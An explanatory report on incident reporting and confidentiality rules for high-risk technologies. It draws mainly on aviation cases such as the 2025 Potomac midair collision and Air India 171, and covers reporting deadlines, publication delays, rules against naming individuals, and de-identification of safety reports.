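# Public incident reporting rules for high-risk technologies and their confidentiality provisions

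## What an incident report is, who receives it and who may read it

Incident reporting rules require or invite people who run hazardous technology to tell an authority when something goes wrong. These rules cover airlines, shipowners, nuclear plant operators and hospitals, and lawmakers have begun to write them for developers of artificial intelligence. Each rule must specify which events count, who reports them, to whom and how fast. Many also have confidentiality provisions, which limit what the authority may publish about the people and companies involved, or how others may use the information. Aviation has an unusually full set of these rules, and most of them applied to one recent accident.

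### The Washington collision and what the public knew

At 20:48 on 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. PSA Airlines, a regional subsidiary of American, operated the jet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, learned of the collision at about 21:00, according to its report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

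The aircraft's operator must make that first call, notifying the nearest NTSB office immediately and by the fastest means available. This requirement is in *Part 830* (1988) of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in the text current in October 2026. It applied to PSA but not to the Army, because the rule excludes aircraft operated by the armed forces. Part 830 does not provide for publishing the message.

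In the first weeks, the NTSB informed the public through press briefings, with board member J. Todd Inman as its spokesperson at the scene. WTOP's *NTSB briefing gives new clues to cause of midair collision* (2025), a local news story from February, reported that the preliminary report was expected in about two weeks and the full report in early 2026.

The NTSB published its 20-page *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on 11 March 2025, with a warning on every page that the information is "preliminary and subject to change". Investigators used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes to the second. They found that the helicopter crew may not have heard the word "circling" when the controller described the jet's path, or the words "pass behind the" 17 seconds before impact. The report describes both crews by role and flying hours without naming them, but it names the investigator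 in charge and the representative of each company and agency taking part in the investigation. In *On NTSB Preliminary Report*, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, stressed to senators that the document contained only facts, with no analysis or probable cause.

The board sent two urgent recommendations with its preliminary report, before it had determined a probable cause. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, to close a stretch of the helicopter route along the river whenever jets use the runway that the PSA flight was approaching, and to designate an alternative route. According to Homendy, a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could be as little as 75 feet from a landing jet.

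The NTSB then held an investigative hearing from 30 July to 1 August 2025, which lasted 33 hours according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. On 27 January 2026 the board met in public and announced its conclusions, which the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarised as failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The full text took three more weeks. In testimony dated 12 February, the NTSB (2026) gave a congressional committee the analysis section so that members could prepare for a hearing. On 17 February, the planned date of public release, the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA the complete report and pointed to the copy on the NTSB website.

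Readers now had 74 findings, 50 recommendations and a transcript of both cockpits up to the moment of impact. The transcript labelled speakers by role and used symbols in place of expletives and words the investigators judged irrelevant. Readers could also consult the docket, the public file of evidence, which had more than 19,000 pages (NTSB, 2026).

The Army handled its own inquiry differently. Funk (2026), in *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision*, reported that the Army finished its report in May 2026 but released it only on 8 October, with parts blacked out, after months of pressure from the victims' families. According to Shepardson (2026), in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*, the key factor was two broken radio transmissions. The NTSB had described both transmissions publicly nineteen months earlier.

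### Accident, incident and near miss

US aviation law defines an accident as an occurrence, between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it, in which a person dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Under the eCFR, a death counts if it follows within 30 days. An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital or involves a broken bone other than in a finger, a toe or the nose. Dented skin or a bent fairing is not substantial damage. The collision met all three criteria.

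The same regulation defines an incident as any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". The word "could" brings in near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Outside aviation, people usually use "incident" more broadly, for any event that caused harm or a failure of safety, including deaths.

Near misses are the hardest of these to define. The FAA counts a near midair collision when two aircraft pass less than 500 feet apart, or when a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. Flying's *NTSB Publishes Preliminary Report on Reagan National Near Miss* describes a departing Delta jet and four Air Force T-38s that came within 100 feet vertically but 0.64 nautical miles (about 3,900 feet) horizontally. At those distances, the event qualifies only if someone in a cockpit reported a hazard. The NTSB can investigate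 an event and publish a report even when nobody is hurt, as it did in this case and after a "loss of separation" between a Black Hawk and a Republic Airways flight on 1 May 2025, which Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* describes.

The number of close encounters counted depends heavily on the threshold. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about once for every 62 airline take-offs and landings. Only 85 of these encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The count also depends on how reviewers classify encounters. An automated FAA system that scans radar data flagged 874 risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's air traffic staff, who checked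 them mainly for compliance with the rules, classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition and a public database of close encounters.

### Three documents that share a name

People use "incident report" for at least three different things. One is the operator's notification, a short message from a company to the investigating authority. Part 830 lists its contents, including the aircraft's registration, the time and place, the number of people aboard, killed and seriously injured, any dangerous cargo, and the name of the pilot in command. The operator must then preserve the wreckage and records and, after an accident, file a written report within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member able to give one. After an incident, the written report is due only if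 the NTSB asks for it.

An occurrence report comes from an individual, usually a pilot or a controller, about something they saw or did. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot landing at the same airport reported a collision-avoidance alert caused by a helicopter about 300 feet below. Air traffic control had not warned the pilot about the helicopter. The pilot suggested better separation between jets and the helicopters flying up and down the river.

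The investigation report is an investigating body's published account of what happened and why, based on evidence gathered from everyone else. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, lets the investigating state decide whether the preliminary report is public or confidential and encourages it to make the final report public, according to the agency's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

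### Who must report, and who can read the reports

Some reporting is mandatory. Controllers must file a report on any suspected loss of separation as soon as practical or by the end of their shift. Other schemes are voluntary and rely on people's willingness to write. The NTSB searched six systems for close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport:

| System | Who reports | Duty | Who can read the reports | Close calls found |
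|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Airline pilots | Voluntary | The airline; ASIAS | 85 (Feb 2020–Oct 2024) |
| Air Traffic Safety Action Program | Controllers | Voluntary | FAA air traffic arm; ASIAS | 26 (Jan 2011–Aug 2023) |
| Mandatory Occurrence Reports | Controllers | Mandatory | FAA air traffic arm; ASIAS; NTSB on request | 90 (Mar 2013–Mar 2024) |
| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and controllers | Unclear (see below) | FAA; the public until 2021 | 30 (Jan 1987–Mar 2021) |
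| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation | Voluntary | The public, with identifying details removed | 33 (1988–2024) |
| Army Safety Management Information System | Army personnel | Mandatory for more serious mishaps, voluntary for near misses | The Army | 0 (Oct 2019–Feb 2025) |

ASIAS is a programme in which the FAA and the airlines pool safety data. The NTSB is slightly inconsistent about whether reporting to the Near Midair Collision System is mandatory. It lists reporting as required in its overview, but notes in the text that the FAA advises pilots to report and that no regulation requires them to.

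The counts cannot be used to rank the systems, because they cover different years and different kinds of reporter, and two people may have reported the same event. The NTSB cautiously estimates that people reported more than 18 close calls a year in the four years before the accident. Radar data suggest there were many more. Helicopters on the two routes in question came within 500 feet of arriving or departing airliners 5.6 times a month on average, or about 67 times a year. The gap does not necessarily mean that pilots withheld reports, since some never noticed the other aircraft and others had it in sight and saw nothing to report.

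These systems send their reports to different readers, and the public sees some of the results. Employers read their own staff's reports. The FAA, as regulator, can order changes and take enforcement action. The NTSB investigates independently but can only recommend changes. After two earlier airline crashes it issued 40 recommendations, and 13 of those addressed to the FAA were classed as "closed unacceptable", meaning that the FAA took no action. NASA, the space agency, acts as a neutral third party between reporters and the regulator by running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

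Before the collision, none of these readers combined the available information. The Army took no part in ASIAS, requested no FAA data and did not routinely use what the FAA published. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the preceding year. PSA could read its pilots' reports but not the FAA's radar-based proximity data. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB may request ASIAS data only for specific airline accidents and with the approval of the programme's board, and it may not publish the data without the board's consent.

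The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data, and limited use of it, made it harder for everyone to see the danger. Limited access explains less than limited use, because the FAA's air traffic arm could read most of these sources and its officials conceded at the hearing that they had missed the signs.

### Finding causes and assigning blame

The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to help prevent future accidents. ICAO states that such investigations are not concerned "in any way" with apportioning blame or liability. Investigators still have to describe what individuals did. In a statement attached to the final report, Inman noted that the controller did not give required traffic alerts, the helicopter crew did not know their correct altitude, the route design was dangerous, and the FAA did not evaluate its own data. Investigators use such findings to ask why a competent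 person erred and what change would prevent others from making the same error, rather than to assign blame. They then issue non-binding recommendations.

A court decides who broke a legal duty and who pays. Lawsuits over the collision have run alongside the safety work. *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision* (Chiem, 2026) reported in August 2026 that American and PSA had settled their claims that the federal government should share or cover any damages they might owe. Many relatives also want investigators to say who was responsible, which a no-blame report does not set out to do. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, responded to the Army's report by asking who was responsible for the decisions that let the risks persist.

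Because the same facts can serve both purposes, lawmakers have created four separate protections for safety information. The first withholds names, so that what the authority publishes doesn't identify the reporter or the people involved in an event. The second withholds investigation records, such as witness statements, even where the conclusions drawn from them are public. The third bars the parties to a lawsuit from relying on a document in court, even if anyone may read it. US rules accordingly treat the report containing the probable cause as a separate category, the "Board accident report" (eCFR, *§ 835.2 Definitions*). The fourth, immunity, bars an employer or regulator from disciplining people for what they report, even when it knows who they are.

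A rule can grant any one of these without the others, and the words "confidential" and "anonymous" make them harder to tell apart. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and does not tell others. Even the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who wrote it, so nobody can ask the author follow-up questions. De-identification removes details that would let a reader work out who was involved, and it can make a confidential report look anonymous to outsiders. The pilot who wrote about the helicopter in April 2024 used a confidential system. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before a report enters the public database, so anyone can now read the pilot's account without learning who wrote it.

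## Deadlines for notifying authorities and informing the public

Most reporting rules set a deadline for first notifying an authority, but far fewer set one for informing the public. As a result, the public can wait months to learn about an accident even when an authority must be notified quickly.

### The parts of a reporting clock

A reporting clock is the time a rule allows between a trigger and a report. A full description of one includes its trigger, its length, who receives the report and what the report must contain. Under Part 830, the US rule for aircraft operators, the clock starts with the accident itself, and the operator must immediately give the NTSB a short list of facts.

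When a reporting deadline starts often matters more than how long it is. Some deadlines run from the incident itself, even if nobody has noticed it. Others run from when the operator learns of the incident, even while the operator is still deciding whether it must be reported. A few start only when the operator determines that the incident is reportable. This lets the operator influence its own deadline, so such rules need a separate duty to decide promptly.

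Shorter deadlines also limit what a report can reliably include. An operator can give a location and a casualty count within minutes, but if a rule requires a cause within hours, the operator will have to guess.

### Why a shorter deadline may barely help

For a clock that starts when the operator finds the event reportable, the public's wait has four parts:

**delay until the public knows = time to detect + time to classify + time allowed to report + time to publish**

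Detection ends when someone who could report the event notices it. Classification ends when the operator decides that the event meets the rule's definition. Publication starts when the authority receives the report and ends when the report is released. The sum includes all the time the law allows the operator, so an early report shortens the wait.

The table applies this to two invented events, with all figures in days. The first is a medical device fault that gives some patients slightly wrong doses and goes unnoticed by hospitals for weeks. The second is an explosion.

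| Invented case | Detect | Classify | Report | Publish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault, 15-day deadline | 40 | 20 | 15 | 90 | 165 |
| Hidden fault, 3-day deadline | 40 | 20 | 3 | 90 | 153 |
| Hidden fault, 15 days counted from discovery | 40 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 145 |
| Hidden fault, 15-day deadline, publication within 30 days | 40 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 105 |
| Explosion, 30-day deadline | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
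| Explosion, 3-day deadline | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Shortening a deadline can never save more time than the original deadline's length. For the hidden fault, cutting the 15-day reporting deadline by 80% saves 12 of 165 days, or 7%. Keeping the 15 days but starting them at discovery saves 20 days, because the manufacturer must then classify and report the fault within the same period. A publication deadline saves 60 days. For the explosion, a shorter reporting deadline saves 27 of the 32 days, because the deadline accounted for almost all of the wait.

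The authority's wait for a report does not include the time taken to publish. In the hidden-fault case, this wait falls from 75 days to 63, a 16% cut. The change is more valuable than the 7% figure suggests, because a regulator can order a fix before it publishes. The four parts may also affect one another. For example, a company that has only three days to write a report after classifying an event as reportable has a reason to take longer to classify it.

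On 8 June 2024, a controller at Mumbai airport cleared an IndiGo jet to land on a runway where an Air India jet was starting its take-off roll. Mint's *AAIB asks DGCA to conduct audits of busiest airports* recounts that neither the controller nor the IndiGo crew reported the incident, and that both appear to have thought they did not need to. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) received a notification the next day, after a social media post had brought the incident to light. A shorter deadline would not have helped if the controller and crew did not think the incident was reportable.

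The bureau's final report followed in December 2026, about 30 months after the event. The same bureau took under seven months to finish its report on a similar runway incursion at Goa in April 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Express Flight Crew's Lapse Probably Led To Runway Incursion* (2026). Because of the post, the public knew about the Mumbai event almost from the start, so the formula is best read as measuring the wait for an official account.

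### The international aviation deadlines

Annex 13 binds governments rather than airlines. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), contains standards, worded with "shall", and recommended practices, worded with "should". A country that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ.

The country where an accident happens must notify the countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft "with a minimum of delay" and by the quickest means available, but the rule sets no deadline in hours. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg or is a turbojet. The notification has 13 items, including the flight's route, the casualties, the extent of the damage and any dangerous goods aboard, but the sender includes only what is readily available. Sending it "shall not be delayed due to the lack of complete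 information", and the sender must supply the missing details as soon as possible. If the country where a serious incident happened does not know about it, the country of registration or of the operator must send the notification instead.

The preliminary report is due within 30 days of the accident, not of its discovery, and sooner if it bears directly on safety. For aircraft over 2,250 kg, it goes to the governments involved and to ICAO. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the investigating state may keep it confidential. Annex 13 recommends but does not require publishing it within the same 30 days if the accident draws "heightened public attention". The NTSB published its preliminary report on the Washington collision 41 days after the accident.

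The investigating country must publish the final report "as soon as possible and, if possible, within twelve months". Before doing so, it must send a draft to the other participating countries and give them 30 days to comment, or 60 if one of them asks for more time. To meet the twelve-month target, investigators therefore have ten or eleven months to finish their analysis, less the time they need to deal with the comments.

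If the report is not ready in time, the investigating country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing progress and any safety issues raised. This is the firmest deadline for informing the public in Annex 13, because the words "if possible" do not apply to it. If neither a report nor a statement appears within a reasonable time, another participating country may ask the investigating country for consent to publish the safety issues itself. Annex 13 recommends that it publish them if it gets no answer within 30 days, but this does not apply if the investigating country expressly refuses.

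Since 26 November 2026 these rules have also applied to some remotely piloted aircraft. ICAO's definition of an accident has covered unmanned aircraft since 2010, but the new text specifies which ones governments must investigate: those certified as airworthy under ICAO's standards, those flown under an international operator's authorisation, or both. Most small consumer drones are not covered by the new text. For a remotely piloted aircraft, an event can count as an accident from when the aircraft is ready to move, rather than when someone boards, until it has come to rest with its main engine off. Investigators' evidence includes the remote pilot station and the data link to it.

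### Reporting clocks in other industries

The table below lists six deadlines from other rules, with their terms as of the end of 2024. The nuclear rows are the most likely to have changed since, because an executive order in May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. Banking groups also petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that month to drop its rule on cyber incidents.

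| Rule | Trigger | Length | Recipient | Does the text become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation occurrence reports (Regulation 376/2014) | An individual, and then the organisation, learns of the occurrence | 72 hours for each | The employer or authority, then the authority | No. Authorities publish only aggregated findings |
| US nuclear event notifications (10 CFR 50.72) | The plant declares an emergency, or a listed event occurs | 1 hour for an emergency; mostly 4 or 8 hours for other events | NRC | Yes, usually within days |
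| US nuclear licensee event reports (10 CFR 50.73) | The plant discovers a listed event | 60 days | NRC | Yes |
| US medical device reports from manufacturers (21 CFR Part 803) | The manufacturer learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Mostly, in a database without patients' identities or trade secrets |
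| US chemical accident reports (40 CFR Part 1604) | A release causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage | 8 hours | Chemical Safety Board | Not automatically. The board has published lists and summaries |
| US material cyber incidents (SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | The company determines that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days | SEC and investors | Yes, as soon as the company files it |

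The chemical and cyber deadlines start at different points. A chemical plant's eight hours start with the release itself, which is workable because the rule covers only releases with severe consequences, and a plant is unlikely to miss those. A cyber intrusion may go unseen for months, and its importance may take weeks to establish, so the SEC's four days start only when the company decides that the intrusion is material. To keep companies from putting off that decision, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery.

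The FDA handles the same problem by specifying whose knowledge counts. For the 30-day report, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event as soon as any of its employees does. The 30 days therefore begin when a sales representative learns of a complaint, even if the safety department has never seen it.

Under the EU's 72-hour rule, a report can take six days to reach the authority, because the employee and then the employer each have 72 hours to submit it. Halving both periods would help the authority a little but would not help the public, who never see the text of the reports. A company's filing with the SEC is itself the publication, so the public can read it as soon as the authority is notified.

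Under the nuclear rules, a plant must phone in a notification within hours and send a written licensee event report, with the cause and the corrective action, within 60 days. Plants sometimes withdraw a notification once analysis shows that the event did not meet the reporting criteria, and the NRC posts both the notification and the withdrawal. The SEC also accepts incomplete initial filings, but a company that does not yet know an incident's effects must say so and amend its filing within four business days of finding out.

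### How often final reports are late or missing

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, found that 63% of investigations into airline accidents from 2019 to 2023 were complete. Its *Annual Safety Report* lists 203 accidents in that period, so about 75 had no final report at least two years after the event. IATA chose a period ending in 2023 because investigations routinely take more than a year.

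The completion rate varied widely by region. It was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, 78% in North America, 75% in Europe, 68% in the Asia-Pacific region, 67% in North Asia, 67% in the Middle East and North Africa, 60% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 19% in Africa.

IATA describes the 63% as reports completed in line with countries' obligations, but the safety report counts completed investigations regardless of how long they took, so the share finished within a year is probably well below 63%. Annex 13 asks for a report within a year only "if possible", so a late report does not by itself breach it. A country breaches the rule if it also misses the anniversary statement. IATA notes that investigators are issuing these statements more often but gives no figure, so the number of countries breaking the rule is unclear.

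Other counts are lower. ACVFFI's *Publication of Final Accident Investigation Reports* (2025), a paper that a federation of crash victims' families submitted to ICAO's assembly, cites an earlier IATA count of 140 completed investigations out of 268 accidents from 2018 to 2023 (52%). It also cites a count by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation of 160 completed reports out of 448 accidents and serious incidents from 2018 to 2022 (36%). The second share may be lower partly because it includes serious incidents, since investigators with limited staff have reason to put fatal crashes first. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported an IATA figure of 57% in September 2025.

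IATA's figure has risen from 52% to 57% to 63% in under a year. Some of the rise is real progress, as investigators finish old cases, and FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* describes a similar trend in ICAO's data. But the latest count excludes 2018, and IATA has revised its accident criteria, so the three figures are not quite comparable.

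In *The Safety Paradox* (2026), Mark Searle, IATA's safety director, argues that so many reports are missing because accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate them. There was one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for about every 760,000 in 2025. This explanation fits a small country that sees one serious crash in a decade. It fits Africa less well, because Africa has both the highest accident rate of any region and the lowest rate of completed reports, which suggests that many countries there never had enough investigators.

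ICAO says that authorities have terminated some investigations and transferred others entirely to different organisations, so final reports were delayed or never appeared. It responded with Amendment 20 to Annex 13. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* describes measures that include delegating an investigation to another country or a regional body, inviting outside observers, and giving the public timely, verified facts. The amendment also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. These measures could remove some causes of delay once the new standards take effect on 23 November 2028, the date given in The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*.

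### Air India 171: a fast report and a slow one

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London, crashed on 12 June 2025 about half a minute after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. The AAIB released its preliminary report on 12 July, the last day of the 30 days that Annex 13 recommends for publication.

The report disclosed a detailed timeline, which Republic World's *One Year On, Final Answers Elusive* (2026) summarises. About three seconds after lift-off, the switches that control fuel to the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and both engines lost power. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The first switch returned to "run" ten seconds after the jet reached its top speed, and the second four seconds later. One engine began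 to recover, and the other relit without regaining enough power. A mayday call followed, and the flight data stopped six seconds later.

The report did not explain why the switches had moved. According to The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026), Western media first widely reported the theory that a pilot had moved them, while many Indian pilots, some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers favoured an electrical or systems failure. In February 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, citing sources in Western aviation agencies, reported that investigators were preparing to call the cutoff almost certainly intentional. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe’*, the AAIB replied that it had reached no final conclusions and called reports that it had finished its investigation "incorrect and speculative". A year after the crash,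 The Week's *Die another day* (2026) still described allegations that outside influence had shifted the blame towards the pilots.

The AAIB's report on the AI 171 crash is the best recent case for the view that fast reports do harm. It included one exchange from the cockpit but gave no cause, which put the two dead pilots under suspicion without enough evidence to show whether they were at fault. Readers could also easily take "the switches moved" to mean that somebody had moved them, although this had not been established. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) explains that the flight recorder shows that a cutoff signal occurred, while the memory of the engine control units may help to show where the command came from and whether it fits a hand moving the switches.

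The case against publishing looks weaker on closer inspection. Since July 2025 the dispute has mainly been about what caused the recorded sequence, not whether the bureau got its timings right, so the report was incomplete rather than hasty. Confidentiality would not have kept the story out of the press, because the Italian report relied on unnamed officials. Publication also let outsiders contribute before the bureau settled on its conclusions. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court called on the government to let the Federation of Indian Pilots put material before the investigators, according to *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026). On 30 November the federation asked the AAIB to examine an electrical failure and fire on the same aircraft in January 2022. It said it was not suggesting that the earlier event had caused the crash, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*.

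The delay to the final report has probably done more damage. In February 2026 the Supreme Court gave the AAIB three weeks to submit it, and in March, around the time that deadline expired, the aviation minister told parliament that the report would be out "very soon". It was still not out by the first anniversary of the accident. Press reports attributed the delay mainly to unfinished engine tests at specialised facilities in the United States, which is a sound reason to wait.

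On the anniversary, the AAIB published the statement that Annex 13 requires. *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review* (Patel, 2026) quotes the statement as reporting "significant progress" in examining the aircraft's systems, recorders and maintenance records, and as urging the media and the public not to speculate. The quoted passages give no release date, identify no safety issue and do not explain why the fuel switches had moved. A country can apparently meet the anniversary deadline while telling the public little that is new.

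In July the bureau gave the court a new date, October, and said it would hand over the report in a sealed cover, which would have informed the judges but not necessarily the public. On 18 November the solicitor general told the court that the investigation was almost over, as Deccan Chronicle's *Ahmedabad Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reported. The government asked for two to three more weeks, according to Mehta in *Air India AI 171 Crash*, while petitioners questioned the repeated delays and demanded an independent inquiry. The three weeks end on 9 December 2026, nearly 18 months after the crash. At the start of December the final report was still outstanding and had no publication date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

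## Limits on naming individuals in public reports

An investigation report usually describes what the captain, controller or ship's master did without naming them. International aviation rules require this, and several countries' laws go further. The rules differ in whom they protect but rarely protect companies.

### The naming rules

Paragraph 5.12.3 of Annex 13 forbids the investigating authority from making public the names of people involved in an accident or incident. It makes no exception for people who have died. ICAO lets a designated national authority approve disclosure of cockpit recordings and witness statements if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations, but paragraph 5.12.3 has no such balancing test for names.

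In other ways the paragraph is narrow. It covers names but not the age or career history that might identify someone, although a neighbouring paragraph allows private information in a report only where it is relevant to the analysis. It also binds only the investigators, so an airline, an army or a newspaper can publish the same name without breaching it.

The EU rule is broader. Article 16(2) of Regulation 996/2010, as reproduced by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), states that the report "shall protect the anonymity of any individual involved". An investigator who left out a captain's name but printed his age and home town might satisfy Annex 13 and still breach the EU article. Investigators also have a duty of professional secrecy, which covers the anonymity of those involved. French law backs this duty with criminal penalties and bans all personal names from investigation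 reports, including those on rail, road and sea accidents.

If a record reveals the identity of someone who gave evidence, the EU regulation lets authorities use it only for the safety investigation, unless a court or another competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm. An airline must produce a list of everyone on board within two hours of learning of an accident, but nobody may publish a name from it until the authorities have told that person's relatives, and then only if the relatives have not objected.

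In the UK, *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2012* bar disclosure of the "names, addresses or other details of anyone who has given evidence" to an inspector. Witnesses may still give copies of their own statements to anyone.

In Australia, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) must not name an individual in a published report without that individual's consent (ATSB, *Subsection 25(1) of Part 4 of the Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003*, 2003). The same condition applies to drafts that the bureau circulates for comment. The names of people who have died are therefore left out, since they cannot consent.

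US practice is less clear. In 2013 the NTSB said that it does not give the media the names of crew and others involved in transport accidents, or confirm names that reporters suggest, according to Poynter's *KTVU-TV apologizes after incorrectly naming Asiana pilots, NTSB admits to wrongdoing*. But it also publishes a docket online. Under a regulation that the NTSB (2021) amended, staff compile the docket from the investigators' factual reports and any documents and exhibits they consider pertinent. The regulation doesn't require them to remove names. An older version of the board's disclosure rules, from the NTSB (2009), described a policy of providing as much information as possible. A docket can therefore contain a name, or enough detail to find one, even when the report uses only job titles. How often this happens depends on which exhibits the staff choose and how carefully they redact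 them.

The differences show up in two test cases, an officer who dies before giving any evidence and a bystander who gives some:

| Rule | Officer who died before giving evidence | Bystander who gave evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 13, paragraph 5.12.3 | Protected | Unclear, since a bystander may not count as "involved" |
| EU Regulation 996/2010 | Protected | Protected, subject to a court or other authority |
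| UK marine regulation 13(1) | Not protected by this paragraph | Protected |
| Australian statute, section 25(4) | Protected | Protected unless they consent |
| NTSB practice | Not named to the media, but the docket may reveal more | Unclear |

### Why investigators name companies

These rules mostly concern the person at the controls, along with the controllers, engineers and others whose actions investigators have to describe. Someone who reports a near miss is in a different position, because their report may be the only sign that anything happened. EU law on occurrence reports therefore defines anonymisation broadly. It means removing the personal details of the reporter and everyone mentioned, and any other detail from which a reader could infer who they are, expressly including the company's name.

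Accident reports normally name the companies involved. ATSB's *Naming organisations in reports* sets out a policy for occurrences since 1 July 2017. The bureau identifies all operators and regulators in aviation; shipowners, ship management companies and the regulator in marine cases; and transport operators and the regulator in rail cases. It also names other large organisations that contributed substantively to the event. Every organisation named gets an advance copy and a chance to comment. *Naming Organisations In Reports*, the policy of Ghana's investigation bureau (AIB Ghana), has applied nearly identical wording to aviation since October 2020.

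The ATSB explains the policy as a way to comply with ICAO's recommended practices and to treat all three kinds of transport consistently. It adds that naming an organisation implies nothing adverse about it, though readers will often infer otherwise. There are stronger reasons for the policy. Companies decide on rosters, training and equipment, so they are usually the ones who can act on a recommendation. Australian law requires the recipient of a published recommendation to reply in writing within 90 days or face a fine, and the public can only follow up if it knows who the recipient is. Naming companies also helps passengers, who can choose their airline but not their pilot.

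As an exception to the policy, the ATSB does not name an operator who is an individual, or whose company name is an individual's name, because that would identify a person. For example, naming a crop-spraying business that trades under its owner's name would probably identify the pilot. The ATSB also does not name organisations with only a passive or third-party role, and it keeps operators' names out of report titles.

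### Removing identifying details

Suppose an airline's safety office receives this report: "On 14 March the captain of flight 412, aged 58 and with 19,200 hours, misheard an altitude clearance and descended 600 feet too low." De-identifying it takes several steps.

1. Delete the direct identifiers, such as a name, address, licence number or staff number. This report has none left, which can give the false impression that it is ready to publish.
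2. Mark the indirect identifiers. Here they are the date, the flight number, the rank, the age and the hours flown.
3. Work out what an outsider could look up. Flight-tracking websites show which aircraft flew as flight 412 on 14 March, and colleagues may know or have access to the crew roster.
4. Decide which details the safety lesson needs. Rank matters if the first officer noticed the error and hesitated to challenge the captain. The exact date probably doesn't matter, although the time of day might if the captain was tired.
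5. Remove or blur the rest. The text might become: "In spring, an experienced captain on a short-haul flight misheard an altitude clearance and descended 600 feet too low."
6. Count how many people still fit, and check the narrative and attachments for details that undo the work. A passing remark that the flight had diverted the day before could be enough.

The count in the last step is usually called *k*. If *k* people fit the published details and a reader has no reason to favour any of them, the reader's chance of guessing right is 1/*k*. Suppose the airline has 600 pilots on this type of aircraft, half of them captains, and that 120 of the 600 flew flight 412 at some point in the year:

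| Published details | *k* | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and aircraft type | 600 | 0.17% |
| Also the flight number | 120 | 0.83% |
| Also the month | 40 | 2.5% |
| Also the exact date | 2 | 50% |
| Also the rank | 1 | 100% |

The date causes most of the loss of anonymity, cutting *k* from 40 to 2. Rank only halves *k*, but it is dangerous here because it comes last and cuts *k* from 2 to 1. If the safety office publishes the rank but not the flight number or date, *k* is 300 and the chance of identifying the person is 0.33%. The final count depends on which details the editor publishes, not the order in which the editor considers them.

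The formula has limits. When *k* is 1, the details fit only one person, but a reader still needs a roster or a well-informed friend to learn the name. A colleague who remembers the flight may identify the captain even from the blurred version. Readers also rarely think all candidates are equally likely. If newspapers have been blaming the captain, readers of a report that could refer to either pilot will not give each a 50% chance of being the person described.

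A publisher also can't be sure what readers will later be able to extract from published material. AVweb's *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* reported that the NTSB took its dockets offline over concerns that new computational methods could reconstruct cockpit audio from published images of sound spectra. Federal law bars the board from releasing the audio, but the images had presumably seemed harmless when the board published them.

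De-identification works much better for near misses than for accidents. The date and flight number of a fatal crash are public, so removing the names of a two-pilot crew leaves at most two candidates for each pilot, and usually one once the report distinguishes the captain from the first officer. In practice, the EU duty to protect anonymity can only keep investigators from making the pilots of a widely reported crash easier to identify.

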